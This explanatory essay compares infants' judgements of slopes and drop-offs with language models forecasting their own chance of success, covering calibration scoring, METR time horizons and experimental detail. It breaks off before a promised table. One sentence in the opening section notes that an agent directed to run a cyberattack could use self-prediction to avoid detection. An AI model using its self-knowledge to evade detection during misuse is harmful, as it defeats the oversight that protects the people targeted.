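# Judging one's own ability before acting: infants on slopes and AI systems

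## What it means to judge one's own ability, and how the judgement is scored

Judging one's own ability before acting means estimating whether an attempt will succeed before making it. Adults do this when they decide whether to jump a ditch or take on a job. Psychologists, above all Karen Adolph of New York University, have studied it closely in infants. Since the 1990s, Adolph has placed babies at the top of slopes and recorded which slopes they try to descend. More recently, AI researchers have studied a related question in language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text. They ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, then have it try the task and compare its estimate with the result.

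Infants on slopes and AI agents both face tasks without knowing whether they will succeed. A 14-month-old at the top of a ramp, with a parent waiting at the bottom, has to decide whether to walk down without knowing whether the attempt will end in a fall. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. When asked to repair a fault in a large program, it has to start before anyone knows whether it will fix the fault or work for a long time and return something broken. In both cases, success depends on ability as well as difficulty. A 20-degree ramp can be easy for one toddler and too steep for another, and it may have been too steep for the first toddler a month ago.

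An AI agent that estimates its chances of success can proceed when they are good. When they are poor, it can ask for missing information, decline, or hand the task to a person. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that a long task takes time and money whether or not it succeeds, so an agent needs a sound estimate before it begins and has to revise it along the way. They also note that better self-assessment can make an agent more dangerous when someone directs it to carry out a cyberattack, because a failed action can lead to detection and an agent that predicts its failures can avoid them.

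A judgement of one's own ability has to come before the attempt. In much of the earlier work on confidence in language models, the model writes an answer and then rates it. Even a forecast requested in advance can become a rating after the fact without anyone noticing, because many current models reason at length in hidden text before they reply, and they can solve a short problem completely there. For this reason, Barkan and colleagues switched off the hidden reasoning for their short coding tasks.

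### Ability as a curve

An affordance is a possibility for action that depends on how well an actor's body and skill fit the surroundings. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term. He argued that perception exists mainly to guide action and that animals perceive what they can do with a surface or an object. For example, a doorway affords passage to a person narrow enough to fit through it, and a slope affords walking to someone with enough balance and strength for its angle.

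Adolph used a sloping walkway to measure how well infants judge their own ability. A ramp connects two flat platforms, and an experimenter changes its angle from trial to trial. The infant starts on the upper platform while a parent calls from the lower one, and an experimenter stays close enough to catch the infant. On each trial the infant gets down safely, falls, or refuses. Refusing means staying put or descending some other way, such as sliding.

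Many researchers used to summarise such measurements with a single critical point: the action is possible on one side of it and impossible on the other. Franchak and Adolph, in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, object that bodies aren't that consistent. The same person at the same doorway sometimes gets through and sometimes doesn't. They also found that researchers had placed the critical point wherever suited them, at a person's best performance in some studies and at 50%, 67% or 75% success in others, which made results hard to compare. Their alternative is to measure the chance of success at every angle and fit a curve. For a walk down a slope of angle $s$, the curve can take this form:

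$$P(\text{success at } s) = c\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - s}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold $\theta$ is the angle at which the success rate is 50% (when $c$ is 1), and the ceiling $c$ is the success rate on the easiest ground. The success rate is close to $c$ on shallow slopes and falls towards 0 as the ramp steepens. The spread $\sigma$ sets how gradual that fall is.

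An imaginary toddler with a threshold of 18 degrees, a spread of 4 degrees and a ceiling of 1 gets down a 10-degree slope about 98% of the time, a 14-degree slope 84% of the time, an 18-degree slope half the time and a 26-degree slope about 2% of the time. Every critical point in the older literature is a place on this curve. A 67% success criterion corresponds to a slope of roughly 16 degrees, and a 75% criterion to roughly 15 degrees. In her slope experiments, Adolph used criteria like these, which are stricter than 50%, to find what the rest of the discussion calls the borderline slope, the steepest slope a given infant reliably descends in a given posture (crawling or walking). Shallower slopes are safe for that infant and steeper ones are risky.

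The curve's ceiling matters for beginners. A child who took a first step last week also falls on flat ground, so the curve might start at 80% success and drop as slopes get steeper, which means no slope is fully safe for that child.

Franchak and Adolph pooled six studies and fitted a curve to each of 178 infants, aged 10 to 18 months, who had walked down slopes. Thresholds rose with practice. Days since an infant began to walk accounted for 60% of the variation in thresholds, and age for 41%. The spread of the curve varied considerably between infants but was not measurably related to age or walking experience. Practice therefore moves the curve towards steeper slopes without narrowing its spread, so a slope 8 degrees beyond their own threshold is as much of a challenge to an experienced toddler as to a new one. Even an infant who judges slopes well still faces a range of angles on which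 the outcome is partly luck.

Measuring the curve accurately takes many trials. With two trials at an angle, an experimenter can only observe success rates of 0, 50% or 100%, so a true rate of 20% can't show up in the results. Researchers deal with this by adjusting the angle as they go, which finds the threshold quickly and concentrates the remaining trials around it.

The attempt rate is the share of trials at each angle on which the infant sets off, whether or not it succeeds. Plotted over the same angles as the success rate, it should be high on safe slopes and drop somewhere near the borderline. If it stays high well past the angle where the success rate collapses, the infant is trying slopes that end in falls, as new walkers often do. If it drops too early, the infant is turning down slopes it could manage. The distance between the attempt and success curves is the basic measurement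 in the infant work.

### The nearest AI counterpart of a borderline slope

For AI tasks, the closest equivalent to a slope's angle is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases its best-known measurement on this time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

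The horizon has grown quickly from about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate for the working-week figure, so it may not be a 50% horizon. A toddler's borderline slope also changes over weeks of walking, so an accurate judgement of one's own ability can go out of date for both infants and AI systems.

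The arithmetic behind the horizon looks very much like the infant curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets it out, and in a slightly rearranged form the chance that an agent completes a task of human length $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. So $h$ does the work of the threshold, and $\beta$ does the work of the spread, with a large $\beta$ meaning a narrow one.

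Adolph's criterion for a borderline slope was a two-thirds success rate, so using the headline 50% horizon makes AI systems look more capable in a comparison with infants. The 80% horizon equals $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$ and the two-thirds horizon equals $h(1/2)^{1/\beta}$, so the two-thirds horizon is the geometric mean of the 50% and 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. By Adolph's criterion, that model's borderline task was between three and four hours long.

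Two details of METR's modelling resemble the infant findings. Agents occasionally fail easy tasks, much as new walkers fall on flat ground, and a curve whose upper limit is fixed at 1 fits these failures poorly. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve and moved its midpoint towards longer tasks. METR also found that curves with the same steepness for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than curves with a separate steepness for each model. Among language models, as among the 178 toddlers, the threshold provides most of the usable information about who is more able.

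The two cases are less alike in their scales of measurement. A degree is the same size everywhere on a ramp, but a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human isn't a fixed step in difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each tenfold increase in human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and climbed steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

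Human times are also uncertain. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and the factor is four when a researcher estimated the time instead of timing a human. Faisal reports that the human times in METR's newest set of tasks are mostly estimates, so the latest horizons are probably less certain than the earlier ones. An independent re-analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, suggests that this uncertainty affects the horizons more than the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another.

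A 50% success rate also means something different in the two cases. Near an infant's threshold, it describes repeated trials on one slope, some of which end in a fall. METR's 50% pools many different tasks of similar length. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which kind of task the agent has been given, which an agent could in principle work out in advance. A toddler on an 18-degree slope can't remove the uncertainty through self-knowledge, because most of it lies in the next few steps. A horizon also can't replace a forecast for each task, because an agent using only its horizon would give every two-hour task about the same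 chance of success and be badly wrong about two thirds of them.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast here is the probability of success that an AI system states before it attempts a task. To score forecasts, a researcher collects one for each task, has the system attempt every task, and records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let $p_i$ be the forecast for task $i$, $y_i$ the outcome, and $N$ the number of tasks.

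Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the tasks to which a well-calibrated system gives 70%, about 70% succeed, and the same goes for every other level. Checking this in full takes a lot of data, since each level needs enough tasks of its own, and many studies report a simpler quantity, the gap between the average forecast and the success rate:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} y_i$$

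A positive gap means overconfidence, and a negative gap means underconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence in every model they tested. A system can have a gap of zero and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a system might forecast a 90% chance of success on every task it goes on to fail and a 10% chance on every task it goes on to complete, with equal numbers of each. Its average forecast and success rate are both 50%, so the gap is zero, but its forecasts are less accurate than if it had forecast 50% for every task.

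Discrimination catches that failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Researchers call it the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", after a graph from which they can also compute it:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{success}} > p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{success}} = p_{\text{failure}})$$

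A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The perverse system above scores 0. Only the order of the forecasts affects the score, so a system that gives 99% to tasks it completes and 98% to tasks it fails has perfect discrimination, even if it fails most of the time.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

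The score gets worse when the stated probabilities are too high or too low overall, and also when they rank attempts in the wrong order. It gives a forecaster no reason to misstate the probability, because if the real chance of success is $q$, the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the stated probability is $q$.

Four tasks are enough to show how the measures can give different results. Suppose a model forecasts its chances of completing tasks A, B, C and D as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then completes A and C and fails B and D. The last two columns repeat the calculation with every forecast lowered by 0.25.

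| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Forecast minus 0.25 | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.1225 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| C | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.2125 |

The average forecast is 0.75 and the success rate is 0.5, so overconfidence is 0.25. The Brier score is 0.275. The AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher forecast. A's forecast is higher than B's and D's, and C's is higher than D's but lower than B's, so the AUROC is three out of four, or 0.75.

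A Brier score of 0.275 is worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster who knew nothing about the tasks would score by answering 0.5 each time. The model does worse than this even though it has real information about which tasks it can do. Subtracting 0.25 from every forecast removes the overconfidence and lowers the Brier score to 0.2125. The improvement is 0.0625, which is 0.25 squared. Removing an average error of size $b$ in this way always lowers the Brier score by $b^2$. The AUROC stays at 0.75, because B still ranks above C.

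Anyone with a record of past forecasts and results from similar tasks can therefore easily correct this uniform overconfidence. A wrong ordering is harder to correct, because applying the same increasing function to every forecast can't put C above B. To do that, the forecaster needs to know more about the tasks or about itself.

The scores depend on the choice of tasks as well as on the forecaster. Discrimination is easier on a set that mixes one-line fixes with month-long projects than on a set of tasks near the edge of a model's ability. A model with an AUROC of 0.8 on one set therefore doesn't necessarily judge its own ability better than a model with 0.7 on another. Uncertain outcomes also limit how low the average Brier score can go. If a model completes a task on 70% of tries, even a forecaster who states exactly 0.7 will average 0.21 on it.

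### From a forecast to a decision

A probability doesn't by itself settle whether to try. Franchak and Adolph make the point with doorways and drops. A 50% chance may be worth taking if the penalty for failure is getting stuck in a doorway, and not worth taking if the penalty is a fall. Write $G$ for the gain from success, $L$ for the loss from failure, and let not trying be worth nothing. Trying then has an expected value of $pG - (1-p)L$, which is positive when

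$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

The cut-off is 0.5 when a failure loses as much as a success gains, and 0.8 when a failure loses four times as much. Barkan and colleagues tested the equal-stakes case by offering models a series of coding contracts that paid \$1 for success and charged \$1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them, which means that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every one. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would accept only the contracts it could complete and make 50 cents per offer.

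Overconfidence does harm only when it pushes a forecast across this cut-off. In the four-task example, if success earns 1 and failure loses 3, the cut-off is 0.75. The model then tries A and B with the original forecasts and scores −2, but tries nothing with the corrected ones and scores 0. When the stakes are equal, the correction doesn't change the score. The model tries all four tasks with the original forecasts and only A and B with the corrected ones, and scores 0 either way.

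Declining usually has some value. A toddler who slides down a steep ramp instead of walking still reaches the parent, and when an agent hands over a task, someone else may still get it done. If the alternative is worth $D$, the cut-off becomes $(L+D)/(G+L)$, so a better alternative raises the cut-off even when $L$ is small. With $G$ and $L$ both at 1 and an alternative worth 0.4, it moves from 0.5 to 0.7.

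Infants don't state probabilities. Their attempt rates record decisions, which depend on the stakes as well as on their estimate of the chances. Suppose an infant knew its success rate on every slope exactly and cared equally about getting down and not falling. It would always attempt a slope with a 70% chance of success, because 70% is above the cut-off, and never attempt one with a 40% chance. Its attempt rate would drop from 100% to zero at the cut-off, while its success rate would fall gradually as slopes got steeper, so the two would match on almost no slope. An attempt rate of 70% is therefore not a forecast of 70%, and subtracting the success rate from it doesn't measure overconfidence as defined above.

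The consequences of an error affect behaviour at this age. Franchak and Adolph review results in which 17-month-olds chose more cautiously at ledges, where an error meant falling, than at doorways, where it meant getting stuck. Adults did the same. On the walkway, an experimenter catches infants who fall, so a baby who steps onto an impossible slope may have misjudged it or may not much mind falling.

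Researchers can ask a language model for its forecast and its decision separately, which they can't do with a 14-month-old, and the two can diverge. By the fifth contract in the contract experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, was accepting about half the offers, which is the ideal rate. But its stated probabilities of success were still far too high. It had reached that rate mostly by becoming warier of losses, so its acceptances alone would have given a misleading impression that it judged its own ability accurately. Across the models, Barkan and colleagues found that decisions roughly fitted the stated probabilities once they allowed for each model's attitude to risk, and they attributed the poor results to the forecasts.

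A child who goes down safe slopes and refuses risky ones is telling slopes apart, however much it minds falling. The overall level of attempts is harder to interpret, because a child could try many risky slopes either because it overestimates its ability or because it doesn't much mind falling. Attempt rates are therefore better evidence about discrimination than about overconfidence. But a child who refused everything above 15 degrees would also look discerning on the walkway, without knowing anything about its own body. To test for this, researchers can compare children whose borderline slopes differ, or test the same child again after its ability has changed.

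Comparing infants with AI systems is an analogy, and the evidence has to show how close it is. It would be close if language models overrated themselves on tasks far beyond their ability, became more accurate with experience of success and failure, and needed new experience when their abilities changed. The analogy would be loose if their forecasts followed how hard a task looks in general, regardless of which model was about to attempt it.

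## Infants tested once at the edge of slopes and drop-offs

A quick way to find out whether practice improves infants' judgement is to test babies of the same age once each, some with a lot of practice and some with little. For decades psychologists did this on the visual cliff, a raised platform where strong glass covers a deep drop. Experienced crawlers were more likely than beginners to cross the glass in some experiments and less likely in others.

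The glass is part of the trouble because infants soon learn that it holds them, so researchers get only one useful trial from each baby. The glass also hides mistakes. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) revisits a famous 1985 experiment in which mothers on the far side made a fearful face and no infant crossed to them. Eleven of the 17 infants had gone over the edge onto the glass before turning back, and would have fallen if it hadn't been there.

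Adolph's sloping walkway has no glass, so an infant who misjudges it falls. *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, 2008) reports tests of 26 crawlers and 25 walkers on this walkway, all 12 months old and mostly from White, middle-class New York families. The walkers had crawled for about as long as the crawlers (3.0 months versus 3.6), but had been walking for only 1.3 months on average.

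### Finding each infant's limit

The ramp was 91 cm long and tilted from flat to 50 degrees in 2-degree steps. The lower platform was about 6 cm below the upper one at 4 degrees and about 70 cm below it at 50 degrees. In each session, the infant first warmed up on the flat walkway until they had crossed its full length four times in a row. The experimenters then looked for the infant's borderline slope with a staircase procedure, in which the result of one trial sets the difficulty of the next.

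The first slope was 4 degrees. The angle went up by 6 degrees after a success and down by 4 after two falls or refusals in a row. The search ended when the infant had succeeded on at least two of three trials at one slope and had failed or refused at least two of three at each of the slopes 2, 4 and 6 degrees steeper.

A hypothetical toddler can always get down slopes of up to 18 degrees and never anything steeper. It succeeds at 4, 10 and 16 degrees, then falls twice at 22. The experimenter lowers the ramp to 18, where the toddler succeeds, then tries 24 and 20, where it fails twice each. After a success at 16, the toddler falls twice more at 22 and succeeds again at 18. The procedure therefore puts its limit at 18 degrees after 14 trials. Real infants took 33 trials on average, partly because they are less consistent and partly because the experimenters added easy slopes to keep them interested.

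The steepest slope a baby could manage averaged 20 degrees for crawlers (range 10 to 34) and 12 degrees for walkers (range 4 to 24). A 22-degree ramp was therefore easy for the best crawler and 18 degrees too steep for the weakest walker. If every baby had faced the same few slopes, nobody could have said whether a refusal came from good judgement or too much caution.

The experimenters tested each infant on a slope at that infant's borderline, one 10 degrees shallower and one 10 degrees steeper. They also tested every infant on 4-degree and 50-degree slopes. They no longer used toys and cereal as lures, and they kept quiet. Only the mother, sitting beside the lower platform, urged the infant on or told it to stop.

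### Crawlers refused and walkers fell

The table gives the share of test trials on which infants tried to crawl or walk down, averaged over encouragement and discouragement.

| Slope | Crawlers | Walkers |
|---|---|---|
| 4° | 92% | 99% |
| 10° shallower than borderline | 75% | 97% |
| Borderline | 33% | 89% |
| 10° steeper than borderline | 15% | 75% |
| 50° | 2% | 58% |

No infant in either group got down a slope 10 degrees steeper than its borderline. The walkers still set off down these slopes on three out of four trials, though they had essentially no chance of succeeding.

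That row alone could mislead, because ten degrees beyond the borderline meant about 30 degrees for the average crawler and 22 for the average walker. A baby who knew nothing about its own ability and simply disliked steep ramps would refuse the 30-degree slope more often. A dislike of steepness can't explain the difference on the 50-degree slope, because both groups faced the same ramp. That slope was also further beyond the walkers' ability than the crawlers', and the walkers still tried it on more than half of their trials.

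Crawlers were both more discerning and more cautious. To separate the two, count an attempt as a forecast of 1 and a refusal as a forecast of 0, and compare the slopes 10 degrees either side of the borderline. If $a_{\text{safe}}$ and $a_{\text{risky}}$ are the attempt rates on the two, discrimination works out as

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + a_{\text{safe}} - a_{\text{risky}})$$

This comes to 0.80 for the crawlers and 0.61 for the walkers. These are rough figures that pool all the infants in each group, and they are somewhat unfair to the walkers, since a baby who tries nearly everything has few chances to show what it can tell apart. The walkers still did better than guessing. Their attempts fell as the ramp steepened, but only at slopes far steeper than they could manage.

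Crawlers were also cautious, refusing a quarter of the slopes that were 10 degrees shallower than their limit. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014), in *The Costs and Benefits of Development*, write that experienced crawlers judge slopes with near-perfect accuracy, separating safe from risky to within 2 degrees. That seems too generous for these test trials, in which attempts declined gradually as slopes got steeper, starting well before the crawlers' limit.

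Infants who had been walking longer attempted the two risky slopes less often. The correlation between walking experience and attempts was −0.51 when mothers encouraged them and −0.66 when mothers discouraged them, so experience accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation with encouragement and over 40% with discouragement. Adolph and colleagues found no such relation among the crawlers, but almost all the crawlers refused the risky slopes, which left little variation to explain.

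The walkers also spent much less time exploring the slope before acting. At 10 degrees beyond the borderline, crawlers waited an average of 18 seconds before they set off or the 30-second trial ended, while walkers waited 5 seconds. Crawlers sat, knelt, turned round and lay down at the top, changing position more than once per trial on the risky slopes. Walkers changed position about once in five trials at 10 degrees beyond the borderline and slightly more often at 50 degrees beyond. Some infants in both groups felt the ramp first, crawlers with their hands and walkers with their feet. They slid down or stayed put on 65% of trials after touching the ramp, compared with 26% when they hadn't touched it.

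Infants may touch a slope because they already doubt it, so touching may not be what makes them careful. Adolph and colleagues lean toward this view. In their account, new walkers didn't see a steep ramp as a reason to stop and check. The walkers had safer ways to get down but didn't see that they needed them. When they did refuse to walk, they mostly found another way down, by sitting, backing feet first, sliding on their bellies or crawling.

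### When infants listen to their mothers

The mothers were to get the infant to come down the ramp on half of the trials, and on the other half to keep the infant from coming down, as if the ramp were a sheet of ice. They were to ignore the actual steepness and could use whatever words, faces and gestures came naturally.

Discouragement from their mothers reduced crawlers' attempts on the easiest slope from 98% to 75%, although all of them could manage its 4 degrees. It reduced walkers' attempts only on slopes beyond their ability, and not by much. At 50 degrees, walkers' attempts dropped by 29%, but they still stepped over the edge on 48% of trials. (The figure in the paper's abstract is more than half.) Walkers had noticed the discouragement, since they hesitated for an average of 5.1 seconds when discouraged and 2.0 when encouraged.

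Older walkers used advice very differently. Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues (2008), in *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice*, ran the same procedure with 24 infants aged 18 months, who had been walking for 5.7 months on average. Their borderline slopes ranged from 12 to 40 degrees. They walked on 91% of trials on the two safe slopes and 12% on the two risky ones, and their mothers' advice made no reliable difference on either. But on borderline slopes they walked on 74% of trials when encouraged and 27% when discouraged. Nineteen of the 24 showed this pattern, four ignored their mothers throughout, and none simply obeyed.

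Mothers might have unintentionally shown more anxiety about steeper ramps, and infants might have used that anxiety to judge the slope. To test this, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues showed 18 members of their laboratory short clips of the mothers with the ramp out of sight. The viewers could tell encouragement from discouragement 89% of the time, but they picked the right risk level out of three only 35% of the time, which is about chance.

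Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues conclude that 18-month-olds recognise when they can't judge a slope well enough by sight and touch, and turn to their mothers then. That would be a notable ability, since it requires awareness of one's own uncertainty. But the data also fit a simpler explanation, in which a mother's voice just makes walking slightly more or less attractive. An infant who is sure of a slope would act the same way regardless, and only one whose estimate is close to the cut-off between trying and refusing would change its decision. Advice would then affect borderline decisions even if infants had no sense of their own uncertainty.

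On either reading, the slope at which advice works shows roughly where an infant's own judgement is evenly balanced. For 18-month-olds, that was the slope where the outcome was in doubt, whereas new walkers started to waver only on slopes where they had no chance of succeeding. This is better evidence of misjudgement than the new walkers' attempt rates alone, which could also come from a taste for adventure.

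### Real drop-offs

Because a slope falls away gradually, a baby might judge it to be gentler than it is. In *Cliff or Step?*, Kretch and Adolph (2012) replaced the slope with a sheer drop between two platforms, with no glass over it. The drop was adjustable up to 90 cm, which is more than the infants' height. They tested 16 experienced crawlers and 17 new walkers, all 12 months old, and 18 experienced walkers aged 18 months. Both experienced groups refused drops that were too big for them, and the 18-month-olds often found another way down. According to Karasik and colleagues, the new walkers walked over the 90 cm edge on half of their trials, and 63% of them did so at least once.

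In this experiment, the mothers and an experimenter encouraged the infants with toys and snacks. Karasik and colleagues repeated it with only the mothers, who encouraged the infants on some trials and discouraged them on others. There were 11 crawlers, 10 new walkers and nine 18-month-old walkers. The largest drop they could reliably manage averaged 12 cm for the crawlers, 5 cm for the new walkers and 16 cm for the 18-month-olds. With encouragement, the new walkers stepped over the 90 cm edge on 45% of trials, close to the rate in the earlier experiment. With discouragement, they did so on 30%. Six of the ten tried it at least once, so the average doesn't come from just one or two infants.

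At 6 cm beyond their limit, the same new walkers tried on 55% of trials when encouraged and 64% when told not to. This reversal is weak evidence, because with ten infants and one or two trials each per condition, a couple of falls could produce it. The experiment supports the large difference between new and experienced infants much better than it supports any fine pattern in how new walkers use advice.

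*Fear of Heights in Infants?*, a 2014 review, argues that infants avoid a drop because they perceive that they can't get down, and that psychologists had confused this avoidance with fear. Infants' expressions don't fit the usual explanation, fear of heights. On the 2008 slopes, infants looked unhappy on only 6% of trials, rising to 15% at 50 degrees. The 18-month-olds at the top of a drop cheerfully backed down it or sat and scooted. In the 2012 SRCD press release *Infants' Avoidance of Drop-Off Reflects Specific Motor Ability, Not Fear*, Adolph advises parents to take extra care whenever a new skill is emerging.

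Perhaps new walkers don't mind falling. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that they fall 32 times an hour in everyday activity, compared with 17 for experienced crawlers of the same age. A baby who has fallen hundreds of times that week might think little of one more. Karasik and colleagues reject this explanation because falls on slopes become rarer over weeks of walking and because infants get upset when they fall repeatedly. But falls would also become rarer if infants came to mind them more, which weakens the first point.

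Kretch and Adolph had infants aged 11 to 14 months face bridges of different widths over drops of different heights. *Toddlers are afraid of falling but not of heights* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that the infants were wary of narrow bridges, where a fall was likely, but indifferent to how far they would fall. Babies of about this age seem to want to stay on their feet. If they also ignore the size of the drop, their decisions at an edge should mostly reflect how likely they think a fall is. Attempt rates would then be a better guide to judgement in infants than in adults.

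### Practice, age and posture

Neither age nor total time spent moving about can explain the difference between the crawlers and walkers in the 2008 study, because the two groups were the same age and the walkers had crawled for nearly as long as the crawlers had. But the groups differed in posture as well as practice. A crawler can lean its hands on the slope, rock back and forth and retreat, whereas a walker who shifts its weight over the edge is already falling, and the experimenters score this as an attempt.

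The 18-month-olds also walked upright, but they refused risky slopes and drop-offs, so standing up doesn't in itself make a child reckless. They were six months older, though, so age could explain their caution. The crawlers were the same age as the 12-month-old walkers, so age can't explain both differences, and neither can posture, which the two groups of walkers shared. Practice is the one explanation that fits both comparisons, although neither isolates it. The correlation among the 12-month-old walkers comes closest to doing so, because those infants were all the same age and all walked.

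The correlation between walking experience and better judgement doesn't show that the experience improves judgement, because the experimenters didn't decide who would walk early. A 12-month-old who has been walking for ten weeks started early, and early starters may be stronger or more attentive for reasons unrelated to those ten weeks. Testing infants once also can't show how judgement improves, whether through falls, thousands of uneventful steps or something else. The evidence on that comes from following the same infants for weeks. Researchers still disagree about whether experience in one posture carries over to another, because new walkers did avoid the drop in one visual-cliff experiment.

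### Whether the procedure exaggerates the errors

The staircase procedure treats a refusal like a fall, so a timid infant who refuses slopes it could manage ends up with a borderline that is too low. This seems to have happened, because Adolph and colleagues found that 65% of crawlers and 36% of walkers occasionally succeeded on slopes 2 to 6 degrees steeper than their borderline.

We would expect some of these successes from anyone. On Franchak and Adolph's success curve, the imaginary toddler with an 18-degree threshold still gets down a slope about 4 degrees past the two-thirds borderline on 31% of tries. The difference between crawlers and walkers is harder to explain this way. It suggests that the procedure underestimated crawlers' ability more than walkers', because walkers tried almost everything and so revealed their limits fully.

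If so, the crawlers' "risky" slopes were less risky than labeled. No crawler succeeded 10 degrees beyond the borderline, but they made few attempts there, at most about 16 in total. Correcting the error would make crawlers look more overcautious and somewhat less accurate. It wouldn't make the walkers look better, because their attempts on their own risky slopes ended in falls.

Dropouts may also have affected the comparison. Adolph and colleagues excluded another 26 infants, nearly all because they became too fussy to finish, and 20 of these were crawlers. Infants cried and whined mostly when they stayed at the top, so the excluded crawlers could well have been the most cautious. In that case, the real gap between crawlers and walkers is wider than the published one.

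The cheering is a more serious concern because it might have caused the walkers' errors. Before any test trial, every infant had learned a game of crossing the walkway and had then spent about 33 trials with two adults applauding at the bottom. This clearly influenced the crawlers, who tried the borderline slope on 93% of trials during the staircase phase but on only 36% once the toys, food and applause had gone and only their mothers encouraged them. Part of that drop comes from the definition of a borderline slope, which the infant had to get down on at least two out of three trials, but 36% is still far below two-thirds.

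The change barely affected the walkers. Their attempts at the borderline fell from 100% to 94%, and they kept trying impossible slopes with no toys in sight and their mothers telling them to stop. The crawlers refused those slopes after the same warm-up and applause. So cheering can sway an infant who is unsure, but it doesn't explain why new walkers were so rarely unsure.

All of these experiments included a warm-up, so a new walker may still have been playing the crossing game it had learned an hour earlier. Reports from home, where nobody is luring babies over an edge with cereal, make this less likely to be the full explanation, at least for new crawlers. *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, a 2013 review, describes mothers noticing a period after crawling begins when their babies would plunge off a bed, a changing table or the top of a staircase if nobody was watching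 closely.

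## AI forecasts on single questions and short tasks

To test a language model's forecasts on short tasks, a researcher asks it to estimate its chance of success on each of several hundred tasks, then has it attempt them in separate conversations. The researcher marks the results with an answer key or automatic tests.

The main difficulty is keeping the model from starting on the problem before it gives its forecast. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol Pays Off* (2026) includes a typical prompt for maths problems. Under this prompt, the model must give its chance of a correct answer in one direct attempt, as a whole number from 0 to 100, without solving the problem or computing any intermediate steps. The reply must begin with an opening bracket, which leaves no room for visible working.

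### Forecasts and confidence in a finished answer

A model can also rate an answer it has already given, which is different from forecasting whether it will answer correctly. Suppose someone asks for the 47th prime number. The model makes its forecast before answering. If it then answers 213, it can notice that 213 is divisible by 3 and give the answer a low rating. It didn't have that clue when it made the forecast. Similarly, an infant who feels itself losing balance halfway down a ramp knows more than it did at the top.

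Most older work measured confidence in finished answers. Earlier neural networks attached a probability to each answer, so researchers could check calibration without asking for anything extra, and they carried the method over to language models. Barkan and colleagues add that much of this work aimed to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Measuring confidence in a finished answer helps a user decide whether to trust it, but a user deciding whether to give an agent a day's work needs a forecast of whether the agent will succeed.

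*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured two kinds of self-assessment in models from the AI company Anthropic. For P(True), the model wrote an answer, saw it again and gave the probability that it was true. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model gave the probability that it would answer a question correctly, without being shown an answer.

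Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to produce P(IK) by adding an extra output to it. They had the model answer each of a large set of trivia questions 30 times. If 20 of the answers to a question were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which pushed the new output towards two thirds. P(IK) is therefore a forecast that the model learned to make from its own graded attempts. In later studies, researchers mostly just ask the model for a number.

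The table shows how well P(IK) worked for their largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks. Neither training set included the school maths problems.

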